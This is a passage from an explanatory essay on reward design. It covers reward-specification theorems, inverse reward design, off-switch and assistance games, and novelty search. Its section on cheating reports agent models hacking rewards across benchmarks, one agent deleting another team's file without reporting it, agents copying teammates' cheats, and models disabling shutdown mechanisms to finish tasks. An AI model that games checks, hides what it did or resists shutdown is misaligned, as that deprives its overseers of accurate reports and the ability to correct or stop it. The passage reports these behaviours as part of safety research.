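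D = v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))

Dividing by p accounts for the fact that the designer writes the reward before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. A bookseller who leaves instructions for a shop has the same problem if she can't predict the stock. Any one good book she names may not be there, so she needs a long list of alternatives. If each book has a one in a thousand chance of being in stock, she has to name about a thousand.

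The formula alone doesn't show that the required information is out of reach. If v is 0.5, w is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get a much larger figure for the coding agent by supposing that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes and that a designer would need millions or billions of outcomes. They suppose each outcome could take that much because it is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. But for D to reach even one terabyte with the same v, w would have to be smaller than 1 divided by a number with more than four trillion digits, which means an arbitrary objective would have essentially no chance of turning out acceptably.

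The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned that one blackout was bad would then learn nothing about any other blackout, which is clearly not how human values work. A second theorem assumes that outcomes fall into groups and that the agent generalises perfectly within each group but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, because a group is then no easier to reach than one of its members.

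That seems too pessimistic about some groups. "The grid runs much as it does now" covers a vast number of detailed outcomes, and a capable agent could bring about one of them in almost any circumstances. If all of these were about equally good, p would be close to 1 and the minimum would shrink to a few bits. The reward would then be safe, but it wouldn't lead to anything new. The result is therefore most worrying for ambitious goals, where the designer wants outcomes unlike any people have seen and judged.

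Marklund and colleagues also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their limited agent is rewarded for the proxy but penalised for straying from the policies that looked best before any information was available. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some strength of optimisation do better than acting without information, provided that some of those starting policies turn out better than others. Developers already do something similar when they keep a chatbot close to its original model during training, or stop the training early.

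The theorem guarantees that a suitable strength exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and the improvement could be tiny. Limiting an agent also limits the good it can do, so Marklund and colleagues are interested in agents that keep updating the reward by asking people or observing them. Their theorem doesn't cover these agents because it assumes a fixed reward. They also note that developers usually train a system for a limited time and then freeze it. A frozen system isn't explicitly maximising any reward, so how far the theorem applies to it is an open question.

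### A shortcut missing from the search

One way to try to avoid a flawed reward is to test many and keep whichever works best. Metoyer (2026) tried this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, using small grid worlds where an agent has to find keys and open doors. The agent received a reward for completing the task, plus an extra reward for satisfying four "needs": to see something new, pick something up, put something down, and open or close a door or box. Twelve numbers set how much each need mattered, how far an event satisfied it and how quickly it returned. Two search methods each tried 120 settings of these numbers. Metoyer then retested each method's leading candidates and kept the one from each that helped agents learn best.

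The searches found useful rewards. On a task not used in the search, agents given one of these rewards succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts, averaged over training, compared with 0.4 per cent for agents given only the task reward.

Metoyer then trained new agents with the same reward on one of the original tasks, but added a free action that reset all four needs to zero. Pressing it paid out everything that the needs were worth at that moment, which at the start of an attempt was 0.64 points. He registered a prediction that learning would collapse, and it did:

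| | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over training | 83% | 14% |
| Training runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average extra reward per attempt | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The agents gained less than 0.05 points of extra reward and mostly failed at the task. Agents that had never had the extra reward did better, averaging 29 per cent in a separate set of runs. Late in training, the agents with the extra reward pressed the button on 8 per cent of steps, less often than if they had picked among the seven actions at random, so they weren't pressing it compulsively. They more likely failed because the reset satisfied the needs that would otherwise have led them to the key and the door, so they got little guidance.

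In an earlier study by Metoyer, agents trained on a hand-designed reward also learned to press a reset button and stopped solving the task, even though solving it was still the best policy under that reward. So checking that the best policy is harmless, as in the recommender example, is not enough when training may settle on a different policy.

The new experiment tested one reward on one simple task, with a button that could be pressed without penalty. It still shows clearly that nothing makes a search avoid a weakness that never affects its scores. Metoyer recommends including the exploits people can anticipate, which would have caught this exploit. That leaves the exploits nobody anticipates, which are the ones Marklund and colleagues worry about.

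### How often current models cheat

Much more capable systems also take shortcuts, but how often they do so varies widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat while working as agents on ordinary tasks. A model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rates were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

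In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A simple check would have counted the task as a success because the space was free.

The claim that reward hacking is inevitable could mean that every imperfect reward can be exploited, or that every capable system will exploit the flaws it finds. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues supports something close to the first. Gray Swan's results count against the second, because the highest rate of reward hacking among models tested on the same 25 scenarios was nearly 80 times the lowest. Newer models don't always have higher rates, either. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and the later Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. The confidence interval for Opus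 5.5 was wide, from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but all of it was below the older model's rate.

Keeping rates of reward hacking low seems to take deliberate work. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic trained a large model on many tasks whose rewards had exploitable flaws, and the model learned to exploit them. The company thinks its ordinary training might plausibly produce a similar model without its considerable efforts to prevent and detect hacks. It adds that the industry still has no general solution to the problem.

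How often a model cheats also depends on its circumstances. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites tests by the evaluation group METR, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. If the cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the teammates who saw it cheated as well. A score of 0.8 per cent on one set of scenarios may therefore be a poor guide to how often agents will cheat in a large team where they can read each other's work.

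Some cheating may also go unnoticed. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting it, and plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect their use. This gives a more reliable count of how often agents use the planted shortcuts, but it could still miss an agent that finds a new one.

Gray Swan tests finished models, so its results don't show what would happen if a developer kept training one against the same flawed checks. A low rate of cheating also doesn't guarantee little harm. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that the consequences could grow with capability even if the rate stayed the same. At 0.8 per cent, a million runs would include about 8,000 with cheating. Deleting a colleague's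 file in each of those runs would be a nuisance, but loosening the safety limits on an electricity grid in just one could black out a city.

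## Treating the reward as evidence of what people want

An imperfect reward does the most harm when a machine treats it as a complete definition of success. The agent that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners maximised its points, though anyone who knew the game was a boat race would have guessed that its designers wanted it to finish. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that machines make this kind of guess. The machine treats its reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and considers which situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

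### Inferring the true reward

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment where they train the machine. For any candidate true reward,

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ e^(βV)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and V is the true return of a machine that pursues the proxy in the training environment. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 she picks rewards at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks one that works well in training. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true reward:

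P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last term is the prior, the probability that the machine gave to that reward before it saw the proxy.

Suppose Alice is programming a robot to cross rough ground. The robot loses 1 point for each cell of dirt and either 1 or 3 points for each cell of grass. The training map has two routes, one over two cells of grass and the other over four cells of dirt. Alice writes a reward that subtracts 3 points per cell of grass, so the robot takes the dirt route.

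If the true penalty for grass is 3, the dirt route has a true return of −4 and the grass route −6. With β = 1, the probability that Alice would write this reward rather than the alternative is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. If the true penalty is 1, the grass route has a true return of −2, and the probability is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or 0.12. Starting from even odds, the robot therefore assigns 88 per cent probability to a penalty of 3.

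Later the robot meets red terrain, which the training map didn't contain. Suppose its prior makes it equally likely that each red cell is lava, worth −10 points, or gold, worth +10. Alice's reward would have worked equally well in training either way, so the odds don't change. They wouldn't change even if her reward had included a number for red terrain, because that number would have had no effect on the robot's behaviour in training.

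The robot can now cross two red cells or make a detour over six cells of dirt:

| Route | If red is lava | If red is gold | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the red cells | −20 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that took Alice's reward literally would assign the red cells a reward of 0 and cross them. A robot that maximised the average of the reward functions that remain plausible would cross them too, because that average is itself a fixed reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case among those functions, so it takes the detour.

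They tested the method by counting how often a robot entered lava in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map had no lava, while 5 per cent of the test map was lava. In the simplest version, the robot could detect each type of terrain. In another, it had two sensors that agreed throughout training but classified lava differently, one as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in both versions, and did about as well when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some lava cells as the target and the robot's caution about rewards did little to correct for that.

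Caution can also make the robot miss good outcomes. The detour saves 14 points if the red cells are lava but loses 26 if they are gold. A similarly cautious book recommender would avoid unfamiliar kinds of book, including some that might change a reader's life. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect that the machine will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

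### When asking is worthwhile

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it observes what the person does. In principle it gains nothing from flattery, because its reward depends on whether the person's goal is met rather than on how she rates the machine.

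*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small game of this kind to work out when a machine would let a person stop it. Suppose an assistant could book a non-refundable course in Greek for a reader who has mentioned Homer. The assistant estimates a 60 per cent chance that the course is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If it asks first, she accepts the course only if it is good for her.

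| Assistant's choice | Course is good (60%) | Course is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book it | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Ask first | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth 4 more than the next best choice. In general, the gain is the smaller of the expected benefit the assistant would miss by doing nothing (here 6) and the expected harm it would risk by acting (here 4). So if the person always answers correctly and asking has no drawbacks, an assistant gains from asking whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Even at 99 per cent confidence, it gains 0.1.

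That gain disappears if the person makes too many mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than booking the course only when e is below 0.4. An assistant that was 95 per cent confident would do better to ignore her once e exceeded 0.05. Ignoring a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an assistant that is wrongly confident will also ignore good answers. Designers can't solve this by making machines as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want is useless. In the simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

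Asking also takes up people's time. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that takes this into account for assistants based on language models. It lists several things a user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the answers would improve its action enough to justify the user's time. In a simulated household it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the system often calculated that it should answer without asking. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly, and asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

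A perfectly rational person may even do better with a machine that doesn't always ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues give an example in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether her computer's operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the values below, and not running it is worth 0.

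| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an expected value of 1. The two do better, with an expected value of 1.75, if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. The best solution is for the assistant to tell the person which code it has, so that she can make every decision herself, which raises the expected value to 2. Partial remedies are less reliable, and Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer to her less.

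### Building houses in Minecraft

Early studies of assistance games used at most about 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both gain a point for each correct action on a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, since most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates two tasks that the standard algorithm had to learn together. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a planner uses these predictions to choose what to do. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, using a simulated person:

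| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant also helped real people, who finished their houses with significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant would remove the others.

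This is good evidence that a machine can infer a goal from a huge number of possibilities. But each possible goal was a complete blueprint, and the person could see which one was hers. A reader who hopes a book will change her life has no such blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a person who has a written task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it, but somebody would still have to describe the task.

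Practical algorithms are also limited in what they can guarantee. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who both learn as they play many rounds of a game. Their algorithms eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a standard conjecture about computation is false. Particular games may be much easier. Building houses is easier, for example, because houses have regular shapes. The guarantee covers preferences that vary between rounds but not preferences that respond to what the assistant does, so it doesn't apply to a recommender whose books change the reader's tastes.

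### The right hypotheses and the right model of people

Bayes' rule only moves probability between the rewards that a machine already considers. Suppose the assistant considers just two values for the Greek course, 10 and 5, when the true value is −10. Both values favour booking the course, so the assistant has nothing to gain from asking. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their Lavaland method would probably fail if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. Their reward functions are weighted sums, and probably no weighted sum of those three values would represent the true reward well.

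*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines assistance games (then called CIRL) in which the machine's model of the reward may be mistaken. It considers this case because the first version of an advanced system may contain errors, and people most need to be able to redirect a machine when its programming is wrong. Such mistakes are likely when goods are hard to specify, because designers have to include the right reward among the machine's hypotheses without being able to describe it.

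The machine also needs a roughly correct model of how people behave. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models are wrong in most applications. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how such an error can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The shape the person wants needs its next block at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

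Suppose the robot gives her shape a probability of 0.25 and assumes that she builds as if she were alone. She places a block at the side. Someone who wanted her shape would certainly do this, and someone who wanted the other shape would do it half the time, so the probability of her shape rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still assigns the other shape a higher probability, so it places a block on top to complete it. If she had placed her block on top instead, the robot would have put one at the side and completed the same wrong shape, so neither move can prevent the mistake.

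The robot has overlooked that she may be choosing her move to tell it something. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have made that clear by placing her block on top, so a block at the side indicates the shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a robot that reasons like this can identify the goal in one step, provided each goal has an action that distinguishes it from the others. Readers would find it harder to signal their goals, since no choice of book clearly means "surprise me with something that will matter in ten years".

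### When there is no single true reward

Even a machine with a perfect model of behaviour will go wrong if it looks for one reward function and the person doesn't have one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extend assistance games to people with several utility functions. They first restate the off-switch results for a person with a single utility function:

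| | Machine is certain of her utility | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses without error | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person makes random errors | Deferring is never best | It depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty |

They then consider people who have to choose between options they can't compare. In the earlier example, law scored higher for money, and music scored higher for fulfilment by the same margin. A person might give money a weight of 0.55 today and choose law, then give it 0.45 tomorrow and choose music. When one career is better on both counts, she chooses it every time. But a machine that assumes a single utility function will treat her changes of mind as errors, which puts her in the bottom row of the table. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will never defer to her.

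Their remedy is to let people answer that two options are incomparable, and to have the machine learn several utility functions. This removes the false evidence that the person is irrational. Their main proposition about incomplete preferences is that, with these changes, no alternative dominates deferring to a person who chooses without error, whether or not the machine is certain. This is weaker than saying that deferring is best, because deferring and acting may themselves be incomparable.

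Benavoli and colleagues also want machines to obey an instruction to shut down, however useful it would be to continue. They cite tests in which several leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. If obedience is worth 100 points and each remaining task 30, four tasks outweigh it. An infinite reward for obedience doesn't work either, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 9, so the reward no longer distinguishes a good way of doing the task from a bad one.

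They therefore give obedience lexical priority (the "non-Archimedean" utility of the title), so the task matters only when choosing between equally obedient options. They prove that this design meets their requirements, so the machine never blocks a shutdown that the person has ordered or causes one that she hasn't.

Strict priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a strict rule against killing might forbid a machine from driving, since any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command is clear enough to mostly avoid this. But a similar problem could arise if the machine could always make obedience slightly more likely, for instance by testing its off switch again instead of working. The paper also argues that a machine would have difficulty learning the priority on obedience from people's choices, so it has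 to come from the designers.

A more radical response is to stop inferring goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing and coding assistant that completes only the text it can predict with high confidence. It fills in routine code and leaves the important design decisions to the person. This suits someone whose values are unsettled, because the assistant doesn't rely on a theory of what she wants. It can save a novelist some typing but is unlikely to suggest an idea she wouldn't have had anyway.

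### Writing a better reward

Careful specification leaves less for the machine to infer. In Shi and Knox's procedure, people find their basic objectives by repeatedly asking why each stated objective matters. For example, a driver who wants to avoid tolls and save fuel mainly wants a cheap journey. The designer can leave out any measure if the reward already covers its causes.

The weights can be set by asking people about hypothetical choices. If a driver would pay $10 but not $15 to save 20 minutes, a minute is worth at least 50 cents but less than 75 cents to her. For one trade-off, ten questions that each halve the range narrow it by a factor of about a thousand, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of measures. This is much more systematic than adjusting weights until the machine seems to behave as intended, which is how even experts often work.

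The procedure depends on reliable answers. Each answer permanently rules out some possible weights, so a single mistake can exclude the right ones. A method that treats answers as uncertain evidence could recover from that mistake. The paper reports no experiments, so it isn't yet known how well people can answer the questions.

Choosing the measures is harder than weighting them. In one of Shi and Knox's examples, peak acceleration is the measure for avoiding collisions, but a car that never braked hard would score well until it needed to stop for a child in the road. They recommend using several measures, so that a system can do well on all of them only by coming close to the real objective. If an objective has no adequate measure, they advise the designer to break it into more concrete parts or define it differently. A designer who did this for books worth having read might well end up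 measuring finished books, star ratings and return visits, the same proxies she was trying to improve on.

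## Searching without a fixed objective

The last of the four questions is whether maximising a reward is a good way to reach the thing people value. Joel Lehman, who searched Goodreads for life-changing books, and the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley argue in their 2015 book for general readers, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, that this method often fails for ambitious goals, even when the measure is correct. For example, a designer who could measure exactly which books were worth having read would still have to find them, and the obvious method of keeping whatever scores well and looking for more like it might not lead to them.

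### Stepping stones and deception

A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push them further in. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the trap to illustrate *deception*, in which moving closer to an objective by its own measure leads away from reaching it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Ambitious results depend on *stepping stones*, which are intermediate results that make later ones reachable.
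2. Stepping stones often look nothing like the final result.
3. A search guided by an objective keeps whatever comes closest to the objective and discards the rest.
4. Such a search will therefore tend to discard the stepping stones, so pursuing an objective can prevent anyone from reaching it.

Suppose a surgeon's memoir led our reader to medical school. She picked it up after a history of anatomy, which she had read because a detective novel mentioned body-snatchers. A recommender that scored books by their resemblance to the memoir would have rejected the detective novel.

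The third step is the easiest to question, since an exact calculation of long-term return would credit the detective novel for the memoir it leads to. But a reward for the final result alone is often too sparse to guide a search, so the designer may have to reward some measure of closeness, which can mislead the search. The argument therefore applies only to objectives that lack a good measure of progress. Lehman and Stanley think good measures get harder to write as goals get more ambitious, because nobody knows the stepping stones in advance.

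### How novelty search works

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes slightly altered copies of the best. The score usually measures progress towards an objective. In *novelty search*, Lehman and Stanley replaced it with a score for behaving differently from earlier candidates:

1. The designer chooses a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that sums up what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it can be the coordinates of the place where the robot stopped.
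2. The algorithm compares each new candidate with the current population and with an *archive* of earlier candidates that were unusually novel when they appeared.
3. The candidate's score, ρ (rho), is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in that comparison.
4. Any candidate whose score is above a threshold joins the archive.
5. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, and the process repeats. The algorithm checks candidates against the objective only to know when to stop.

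In symbols, if μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of candidate x, then

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Suppose k is 2 and the archive contains robots that stopped at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (6, −8). The goal is at (3, −1), just behind a wall. Three new robots stop at the points below. For simplicity, we compare them only with the archive.

| Robot | Stops at | Distances to two nearest neighbours | ρ | Distance to goal |
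|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 and 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (3, 4) | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | (0, 8) | 8 and 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

Rewarding closeness to the goal would favour A, which is stuck against the wall, whereas novelty search favours C, which may have found the way round. If the threshold is 4, B and C join the archive. Another robot that stops where C did will then have neighbours at distances 0 and 5, so it will score 2.5 instead of 9.

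Lehman and Stanley argue that an algorithm like this won't wander forever, because the world limits how many different things a candidate can do. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and once the archive contains them, the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright for longer. They also used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so the search tries simple behaviours before complicated ones.

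### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot with sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. They used two mazes with dead ends that led close to the goal. The harder maze required the robot to move much further from the goal before reaching it. Three versions of NEAT selected robots by novelty, by straight-line distance to the goal, or at random. Each version ran 40 times per maze, testing up to 250,000 robots per run.

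| Selection | Medium maze: runs solved | Average robots tested | Hard maze: runs solved | Average robots tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Distance to goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | – |
| Random | 21 | – | 4 | – |

On the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. (The paper later gives 4 successes instead of 3, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Novelty search also found simpler solutions. On the medium maze, its successful networks averaged about 25 connections, compared with 67 for the networks selected for closeness to the goal.

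Distance along the corridors would have been a better objective than straight-line distance, because the search wouldn't have been drawn into dead ends. But the designers would have needed a map of the maze to measure it. For an ambitious goal, the equivalent of the map is a list of the stepping stones that the search is supposed to find.

The second experiment used a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as it could in 15 seconds. To describe its behaviour, the algorithm recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass every second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, with a longest walk of 13.7 metres. Those from a search that rewarded distance averaged 2.88 metres, with a longest walk of 6.8. More than 40 per cent of the distance-rewarded runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, perhaps because lunging forwards earns more at first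 than a clumsy attempt at walking. The experiment didn't include a comparison with random selection, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from novelty and how much from removing a misleading objective.

Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is better than pursuing objectives. Novelty search does not select for improvements to a solution it has already found, so they suggest finding a rough solution with novelty search and then refining it with an objective. They cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest but novelty combined with the objective found more exact solutions.

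### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got slightly altered offspring. Users could publish images for others to continue breeding. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the brightness of every point from its coordinates, and the NEAT algorithm altered the networks. Users had no common goal, but they found pictures of butterflies, cars, faces and a well-known skull. Some of the skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

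*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) took six Picbreeder images and made each one the target for the same algorithm. A program now scored every image by how closely it matched the target. The population was ten times larger than on the website, and each of the 20 runs per target could last 30,000 generations. The table below compares the original images with the successful copies. It gives each network's size as the number of functions (the network's units) followed by the number of connections. The figures for the copies are averages.

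| Target | Size of original | Size of copies | Generations to original | Generations to copies | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 / 5 | 19.5 / 23.4 | 1 | 3,774 | 14 |
| Crescent | 7 / 7 | 20.3 / 26.4 | 12 | 3,500 | 11 |
| Eye | 10 / 16 | 18 / 24 | 12 | 4,840 | 1 |
| Warp | 9 / 12 | – | 5 | – | None |
| Butterfly | 25 / 75 | – | 90 | – | None |
| Skull | 23 / 57 | – | 74 | – | None |

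The algorithm and the type of network could produce these images, because they had done so before. To check the scoring, Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network layout for the simple target and left only the connection strengths to evolve, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They argue that a better way of comparing images would make the search less successful, because it would more accurately penalise the intermediate images that lead to the target. For example, the first seven or so generations that led to the eye look nothing like an eye.

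The table makes the comparison look more even than it is. The skull's line of descent took 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images, but that count excludes all the lines that led elsewhere. Picbreeder's users only had to find something they liked, which is much easier than finding one particular picture, as the program had to. As Woolley and Stanley say, the users probably wouldn't have found the skull either if they had started again. People who came to the site to breed a particular thing were often frustrated.

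Woolley and Stanley accept this and think we should judge such a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things rather than by whether it can produce the same thing twice. That standard suits some hard-to-specify goods quite well. Many different books may matter to a reader, so she doesn't need the particular memoir that sent someone else to medical school. But a patient with a rare disease needs a treatment for that disease, and a search that finds other interesting molecules hasn't helped her.

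Picbreeder also relied on human judgement at every step. Its users had no common objective, but they had tastes, and they rejected far more images than they kept. The experiment therefore compares a fixed target with people's changing sense of what is interesting, not with the absence of any standard. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tries replacing Picbreeder's users with AI models.

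### The same skull from a different network

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can reproduce the Picbreeder skull, which Woolley and Stanley's evolutionary search failed to do. It repeatedly adjusts all of a network's connection strengths, or weights, by small amounts that reduce the error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to train a network to copy the skull, and the result was practically identical to the original. So a search with a fixed target can reach the skull if it has a suitable method. However, this search needed a layout adapted from the original network, and it had the finished picture to copy, which nobody has when searching for something new.

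Kumar and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, were mainly interested in what happened inside the two networks. Each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture, so they could see how each network built the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and later layers built on it. Changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing any weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

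They call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because unrelated features interfere with one another. They compare it to messy code with the same calculation pasted into many places. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a face, so later images inherited it. Gradient descent trained the network directly to produce the skull, and nothing in that process favoured learning symmetry first.

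More speculatively, Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured representations could impair creativity and learning in large AI models, especially at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little training data. One of their examples is GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 answered correctly, but they acknowledge that it may have learned a single method of addition or just covered more cases. They also don't claim to know what caused the difference between the skulls. NEAT starts with small networks and grows them, which may have helped, but Woolley and Stanley's bloated networks also came from NEAT, which suggests that the fixed target mattered too.

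Two later studies make the link with open-ended search look weaker. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) also trained networks to copy Picbreeder images, then repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed clearer patterns and more symmetry. To measure this, they changed each weight slightly, asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object, and scored the network by the share of weights for which it did. Scores were highest at a particular number of layers, which differed from image to image. Networks shrunk to the same size by three standard methods scored zero. Gradient descent can therefore find partly organised solutions to a fixed target, but only with the right architecture.

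In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, again including Lehman and Stanley, train a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity. The main network is trained both to do its task and to keep its activity easy to compress. With this addition, a network trained to copy the Picbreeder butterfly developed much more regular internal patterns. On a problem in modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, like the hours on a clock), a small language model trained this way needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve new examples as the same model with only a standard technique for keeping weights small.

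Sheppard and colleagues conclude that adding a well-chosen term to the objective may achieve what Kumar and colleagues thought might require open-ended search. If they are right, a fixed objective doesn't have to produce a disorganised network. The problem with the copied skull was that its objective did not specify how the network should be organised, and a designer can add that. No one has yet tested whether the more regular networks are also more creative.

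### Novelty as a reward

Novelty search still uses rewards, because it gives every candidate a number and favours the highest. The reward depends on the past, so the same behaviour can score 9 one day and 2.5 the next. As with the librarian's displays, adding the relevant history (here the archive) to the description of the state would make the reward Markov. The maze experiments therefore give no reason to reject the reward hypothesis, but they do show that the number a search maximises can be quite different from the number people use to judge the result.

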